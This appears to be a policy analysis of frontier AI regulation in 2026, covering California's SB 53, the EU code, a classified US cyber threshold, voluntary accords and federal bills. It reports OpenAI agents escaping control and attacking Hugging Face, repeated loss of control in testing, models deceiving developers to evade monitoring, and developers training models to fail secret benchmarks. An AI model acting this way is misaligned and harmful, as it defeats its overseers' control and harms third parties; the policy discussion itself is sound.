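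In the biological example, a signatory would still choose the test cutoff but would have to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories give the AI Office each framework within five working days of adopting it, and normally give it a report on each model by the time of release.

The AI Office does not approve frameworks in advance, so a weak one can take effect. But a company's finding that a risk is acceptable does not bind the Commission. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the company to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

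By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
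|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, who must justify them to the AI Office |
| Outside check | None required | State office oversees developers | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | AI Office can evaluate the model |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
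| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |

### The case for "trust but verify"

California's approach rests on an argument made in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out of Newsom's request for advice from three academics and policy experts in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report finds that developers have most of the relevant expertise but disclose little in key areas, such as their safety practices and testing before release. It therefore recommends that the state require disclosure and make sure that others can check it, an approach it calls "trust but verify".

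Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, Bommasani and colleagues favour relying on industry expertise only alongside robust ways to verify companies' claims independently. Outside evaluators with legal protection, whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release would provide this verification. The researchers take no position on any particular bill, but they advise policymakers to plan for changing the thresholds that decide whom a law covers, including what those thresholds measure.

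The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reviewed SB 53's first year in *Trust but Verify* (2026) and based its case for the law partly on timing. It argued that acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed, and that SB 53 addresses this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. By this reasoning, even a poor threshold has some value once a company publishes it, because outsiders can see that it is poor and legislators can respond.

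Carnegie's reviewers do not think SB 53 is sufficient. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They are informed supporters more than independent judges. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the review and the earlier California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led that report, helped write the review, and now works at Anthropic.

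Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". The Illinois audits should meet part of the objection about compliance, since an auditor will look for breaches without waiting for a tip.

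Disclosure duties also face a legal risk. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. Sokhansanj points out that opponents could use the same arguments against other AI transparency laws. By July 2026 the case had reached a federal appeals court, according to the Open Markets Institute (2026), which supports the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with AB 2013 instead of suing.

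### Weak, vague and amended frameworks

A developer can meet its duty under SB 53 with a weak framework. For example, it could lawfully set its cutoff for biological help at ten times the success rate of people working without the model, publish that figure and release every model that scored below it. Publishing the figure would invite criticism, and the developer could not lawfully mislead the public about the danger, but the state could not make it choose a lower figure. An Illinois auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its framework would also find nothing wrong.

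Vague wording led to a dispute within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for such models to prevent behaviour such as deception and sabotage of safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

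OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed that the model lacked such independence, but said it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

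OpenAI had written the rule and then, at release, decided what it meant. A court could reject that interpretation only if the Attorney General sued, and his office would not say whether it was investigating. SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, a defense that is easier to make when the rule is vaguely worded.

The Midas Project's next complaint concerned a much plainer promise in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet its legal duties. The framework commits the company to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers in the European code. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI did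 assess the models under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that document does not cover loss of control.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. If it never assigned the tiers, it appears to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may still have failed to publish the summary of results that the law requires. Even if a court counted each release as a separate violation, the penalty could not exceed $3 million.

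Outsiders could make this complaint only because OpenAI had promised something they could check. A company can dispute penalties more easily under a loose framework than a precise one, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to write less precisely and to keep their stricter promises in a separate document. The Midas Project's February complaint treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. OpenAI now presents the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that deals with regulation, and a court may have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework still counts.

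A developer can also amend its framework before releasing a model. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, which no official has to accept. It could therefore raise a threshold, release a model the next day that would have crossed the old one, and explain the change four weeks later, although the report it must publish with the model might reveal the change sooner. In February, Anthropic replaced a research threshold that its models were approaching. A change like this would be lawful if the company published its reasons in time.

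Banning amendments would be worse, because companies would have to keep thresholds they knew to be wrong. The European code deals with the problem better. A signatory must send the AI Office its revised framework within five working days, and the Commission can still act if the new threshold leaves too much risk.

### The Hugging Face attack and the suit against OpenAI

SB 53's incident-reporting system faced its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a theft of weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts,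 but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI announced the attack anyway, but another company might not. An attack that does little damage can still show that a developer has lost control of a capable model, which is the kind of evidence "trust but verify" is meant to collect. The European code makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable within five days, even if no one is hurt. Wiener argues that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

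In August, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law, having lobbied against SB 53 the year before. It wanted the state to require tighter cybersecurity and monitoring of new models during training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller rivals would find the costs harder to bear. That is a reason to look carefully at how the state would write the rule, but monitoring during development would address a gap in the law.

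On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with already public information.

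OpenAI responded that California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with the Attorney General's office.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was safe, which comes close to alleging a breach of the central duty in SB 53. But he is seeking much more than SB 53's fines. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If he succeeds, a court will decide what safeguards OpenAI should have had, regardless of what its framework required, and other developers will have to guess how far the ruling applies to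 them.

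## The US government's classified threshold for cyber capabilities

In its suit, California asks a judge to decide, after an attack, what precautions OpenAI should have taken. For one danger, cyberattacks, the federal government has tried to set a threshold beforehand. This is the clearest case so far of a government setting the threshold itself instead of leaving it to developers, though the threshold is classified and only a few people are allowed to know it.

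Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic delayed its release and first gave a preview to 150 participants in cyber defence, hoping they could repair the flaws before attackers found them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Officials had this recent example to work from when President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a government procedure for giving defenders a similar head start.

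### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defence of computer networks, but Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave three bodies 60 days to build a test and a procedure for using it. These were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

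The agencies first develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They then determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the terms of the biological weapon example, they choose both the capability threshold and the test cutoff. The order does not require them to decide how much risk is acceptable before setting these.

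The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order's phrase "such a determination" could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model has reached it. Merve Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, reads it as giving the director the final decision on each model (Hickok 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

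The developer can then ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. General release can come after the partners' early access.

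An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, telling reporters that he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, welcomed the change because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases". But a review that never delays a release is useful only if the testers can finish in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a review too short to identify the risks as a possible gap, along with narrow criteria and companies that decline to take part.

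The government controls the measurement, but crossing the threshold does not oblige the developer to do anything. OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during development once the company rates a model Critical, whereas the developer of a model that the NSA designates as a covered frontier model receives only a request for access. The order prescribes no filter, security standard or condition for release, and section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

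### What a developer can decline

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out on the day of the signing that companies can decline the program but not the label. The NSA may assess any model it chooses, and the order requires it to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company might not learn that the NSA has assessed its model, or how the model scored. The order creates no legal right that a company could enforce against the government, so it offers no route of appeal.

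Before a model is released, only its developer has it, so the NSA can hardly benchmark it without the developer's help. After release, the agency can test the model like any other customer, but by then attackers can use it too. A developer that stays out of the programme can't avoid the label, but it can probably delay it until after release, when the early warning is much less useful.

### The unpublished framework

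The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. The White House announced this two days later but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also classified. The framework, which sets out how companies and the government deal with each other, is not classified, and observers had expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not intend to share a document with everybody merely because it was unclassified.

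On 4 August, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement. Public information about it comes mainly from people briefed on that meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either the capabilities or the risk. Several officials from different agencies jointly review the models, which they want to be as close to launch as possible.

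During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff could make only restricted use of the model while the government examined it. If so, the framework goes further than most proposals, which have tended to leave out companies' internal use of unreleased models. But the limit would last only as long as the review, and the incidents of 2026 began well before any model was ready for launch.

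The exclusion of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to defend on security grounds. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exclusion. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after publishing it, and some of the strongest come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Washington worries about most. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, though, which is a reason to test the closed ones first. The framework exempts open-weight models because of how they are distributed, whatever their cyber score, whereas a threshold based only on cyber ability would apply to any model that reached it.

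### Reasons for secrecy and objections to it

There are serious reasons to classify the benchmark. As Hickok acknowledges, an adversary who saw the tests could work out which kinds of attack the US government can and can't detect. Developers who knew the exact problems could also train a model to fail them while leaving its wider hacking ability intact. These reasons apply to the test problems and probably to the exact cutoff, but much less to the rules on confidentiality, the length of the review or how officials choose trusted partners.

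Developers cannot easily plan for a threshold they have not seen. By contrast, OpenAI's staff can read their company's definition of a Critical model and prepare safeguards as a new model approaches it. The order lets a developer ask early about a particular model, but the developer may get only a yes or no, which is little help in predicting the answer for the next model. Officials also prefer to receive models near launch, so the answer may arrive after the company has spent most of the money and promised customers a release date.

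Outsiders cannot check the government's work. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually review. If the NSA applied its threshold strictly to one company and leniently to another, no one outside government could bring a complaint like the Midas Project's against OpenAI, because that complaint relied on a published framework. Hickok also cites reports, from days after the signing, that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Without those assessments, outsiders would have even fewer public results to compare with the NSA's.

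Officials have also told some companies more about the framework than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details on the morning of the August meeting. Both accounts can be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text. Either way, they knew more than their smaller competitors, whom officials largely left out of the preview, as Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a concern that companies that have not been briefed may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

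The review could help or hurt open-weight developers. They don't go through it, which may help them catch up. But they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and some don't know whether they could submit a model for review.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have to withhold some portions for national security, but asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The letter adds that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. A day later the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models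 remains hidden* (2026).

### A proposal for outside assessors

Publication would not fix another weakness, which is that the same agency sets and applies the standard. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu reads the order as giving the NSA director both jobs. If the benchmark is flawed, no outside expert is in a position to notice. Dangerous models would keep passing a test that missed an important hacking skill, and the NSA would have little reason to suspect a problem.

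Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as agencies do when they authorise cloud computing services that an outside assessor has examined. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the department.

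The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is valuable. The second part of Liu's proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. A bank or power company could then see whether it qualified, and would have grounds to complain if officials chose a less suitable competitor instead.

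This would be an improvement, and it would not require the government to reveal the test. But the assessors would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. Their findings would presumably remain classified, so developers would still be guessing. The agencies could reduce that problem by publicly describing the capability threshold while keeping the test problems and the cutoff secret. OpenAI's framework already describes what counts as Critical without listing the tasks it uses to check. With a similar description from the NSA, developers would know what to prepare for, and attackers would learn very little.

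### The September accord

On 29 September the administration took a different approach to the same companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed under SpaceX in later reports) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They also promised the audits and board reviews described earlier, and enough power for oversight staff to stop models from hacking into systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

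He also gave reporters a reason for leaving the work to them, saying the models were so complex that it was "very hard" for somebody to come in and get into them. Four months earlier, he had ordered the NSA to measure the models. The two positions are compatible if the government is competent to test for hacking ability, where its own agencies are expert, but not to judge a company's controls as a whole. The accord does not cancel the June order, and Liu was still proposing improvements to it in October.

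The two arrangements also cover different dangers. The NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do, for instance when a hacker uses it. Many of the alarming events of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, involved models doing things nobody had asked them to do. The government has set no threshold of its own for that kind of behaviour, and under the accord each company decides what counts as adequate control.

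To oversee this work, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in early October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. The Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so any penalty would have to come from a department with its own legal powers.

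In early December, the Force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Its minimum internal standards are due by the end of January, and according to Stan, it will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance.

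The government has thus helped to set the timetable, but each company writes its own standards and chooses the auditor who will apply them. A company can hire that auditor a month before it has to have any standards. The auditor could still catch the company breaking its own rules, which would be useful, but would have no common minimum for judging whether those rules are too weak.

### Whether releases need government approval

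Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, but within weeks several observers concluded that the United States had one. Their main evidence is how the government treated two companies in the summer of 2026.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade the company to pause the release, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government did not publish its directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*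 (2026). Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC (2026) reported.

Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and the company restricted it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that week, and told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). The company said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI executives also said that the voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models.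 Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. In early July the restrictions ended and OpenAI prepared a broad launch.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argued that the second case resolved whether the government had singled Anthropic out, which the first case had left unclear. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI "voluntarily" agreed only after seeing what had happened to its competitor. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has called the August framework part of a "de facto licensing regime". Both organisations signed the September letter and are critics of the policy, despite their opposing politics.

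The White House rejects the description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said of GPT-5.6 in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order as barring mandatory licensing, but the order states only that nothing in section 3 authorises a licensing requirement. That leaves other departments free to use their existing powers, as the Commerce Department did. The claim that companies decide for themselves is also hard to reconcile with the Anthropic case, which the Congressional Research Service describes as the administration "requiring" the company to suspend access.

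For these two companies, the practice in June and early July amounted to approval before wide release. One company went ahead without the government's agreement and lost the use of its models, and the other waited. By 10 July, both had received "nods from the government before wide release", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). But this was not a licensing system in the ordinary sense, because it had no application procedure, published criteria, deadline or appeal. It also did not depend on the new cyber threshold, since officials stopped two models and delayed a third before the threshold was due in August.

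Two launches in one summer are too few to establish a permanent rule. The August framework is voluntary, and OpenAI attributed its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September to its own tests. But the Commerce Department's intervention showed developers that declining a request might have consequences. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider how the intervention affects companies' compliance with a formally voluntary framework.

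## US bills on standards, licensing and the power to block models

Three federal bills would replace that summer's informal pressure with a law on who may block a model and on what grounds. Each would give the government a different role. California legislators have proposed limits on how fast AI may improve.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since revised FRONTIER. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Hashim and colleagues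 report that the two are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. A day earlier, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy had released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, not yet formally introduced. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress.

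### How the three federal bills work

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. FRONTIER would give the government the smallest role. Its July version, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.

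The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation. A new company that had spent $12 billion but earned $1 billion would not need one, no matter how dangerous its model was.

The government would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, but developers would choose their own thresholds. The verification organisation, a private body paid by the developer, would judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

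To block a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The harm would have to be similar in size to the harm covered by California's SB 53. An order could cover development and internal use as well as release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A developer that defied an order could be fined $10 million per violation per day, far more than SB 53's highest fine.

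Under MONITOR's licensing system, verification organisations would assess each advanced model. The burden would in effect fall on the developer, which could not release a model until the regulator approved it. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had already argued that the law should require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it.

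Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside each company would test a model against federal standards both before staff used it and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Maloy said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That suggests the developer would have to make the initial case that a model is safe, though the sponsors also promise due process.

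In the table, the FRONTIER column takes its procedures from the July version and its treatment of state law from Trahan's revision.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety standard | Developer, within minimum requirements for frameworks | Regulator, through its decisions on approval | Government |
| Who runs the evaluations | Developer, checked by a licensed verification organisation | Verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
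| What stops a model | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Lack of approval | Failure to meet the standards, or a finding of unacceptable danger |
| Who must make the case | Commerce Secretary | Developer, in effect | Developer first, then the Secretary for a block |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The bills would also take time to take effect. FRONTIER's July version gave the new regulator 180 days to write its main rules. Under MONITOR, the Commerce Department would have to set up an office before it could grant licences. Under SAFE, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra in about eight months, so developers might release several generations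 of models before SAFE's standards applied to any of them.

### A model that the developer thinks is safe

Suppose one of the largest developers has built a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. In the company's trial, volunteers who use the model succeed 1.4 times as often as those who don't. The company's cutoff is 1.5 times, so it considers the model safe. Government scientists repeat the trial with better prompts and get 2.2 times. Nobody knows of a group planning an attack.

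Under FRONTIER, the company has followed its own framework. The verification organisation might agree with the government, but the July summary includes no rule that a poor assessment alone can stop a release. The Secretary would have to show that the risk was imminent, which is difficult without a known plot. A provisional order followed by a final one would last at most 135 days in total before the government needed a new finding. The company would probably release the model, perhaps after a delay.

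Under MONITOR, the company could not release the model until the regulator approved it. The company could improve its filters, run a larger trial or try to persuade the regulator that the government's scientists were wrong. It would bear the losses from the delay, so it would have a strong reason to settle the disagreement quickly.

Under SAFE, the dispute would begin before the company's own staff could use the model. If the government had also set its cutoff at 1.5, the model would fail, because the result from the government's evaluators would count. But if the company finished the model during the first 18 months, the Secretary would have only the emergency power, which Jacobs describes as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government would then face nearly the same difficulty as under FRONTIER.

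The government could also be mistaken. Its figure of 2.2 might come from a small trial in which the volunteers with the model happened to be more skilled. Under FRONTIER, that error would keep a safe and useful model off the market for a few months at most, while under the other two bills it could do so for longer. If the company is mistaken, however, FRONTIER would let people use a dangerous model while the government waited for stronger evidence. A test of imminence suits a model that has escaped or is already attacking computers, but it is poorly suited to biological weapons, because an attacker may prepare for months without anyone noticing.

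### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Blocking a model would be harder under this draft than under any of the three bills. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

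FRONTIER also requires an imminent risk of about this size, so it differs from Anthropic's draft mainly in what happens during the dispute. Its July version lets the Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer in the example could sell its model while the court compared the two trials, unless the judge granted an early order.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that it does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending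 a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a suspension order harder to get than under existing law.

Evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves. Developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects these auditors to compete by offering cheap audits that trouble companies as little as possible. Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

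Hashim does find some improvements over FRONTIER in the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints.

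Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved, because in June the Commerce Department used an unpublished directive to cut off access to two of the company's models. Hashim believes this treatment shaped the draft and that the company put its own protection first. FRONTIER's written findings, time limits and hearings would also protect a company from arbitrary treatment, without leaving a disputed model on sale throughout the case.

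### Verification organisations and government testers

Both FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on verification organisations, an industry that hardly exists yet. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that promotes such organisations, argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he calls instead for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes.

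Competition may encourage verifiers to develop better tests, but a developer that chooses its own verifier can choose a lenient one. FRONTIER's July version tries to prevent this by having the government license and oversee verifiers. Verifiers could inspect a company's unredacted records at any time, and the law would forbid them to misrepresent their findings. A verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

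These safeguards are much stronger than self-certification, but the developer would still be the verifier's customer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, in a comment on OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework, that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one run by a new private industry.

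That is an argument for SAFE's approach, although the Institute also warns that the strength of a federal check depends on CAISI's capacity to carry it out. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. SAFE would require even more, because its evaluators would also test models that companies planned to use only internally. If Congress passed SAFE without paying for those evaluators, developers would face long delays or superficial tests.

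### Limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE would also let the government control how quickly AI improves. CAISI could require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the resources they use for development, such as computing power, and maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

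The main worry behind these powers is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Whitesides is backing a narrower bill that would have CAISI monitor self-improvement.

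California may act sooner. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced several AI bills on 7 December, the first day of the state's new legislative session, including one that would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI. Two others, AB 1 and SB 27, would give the state more power over developers without imposing a moratorium.

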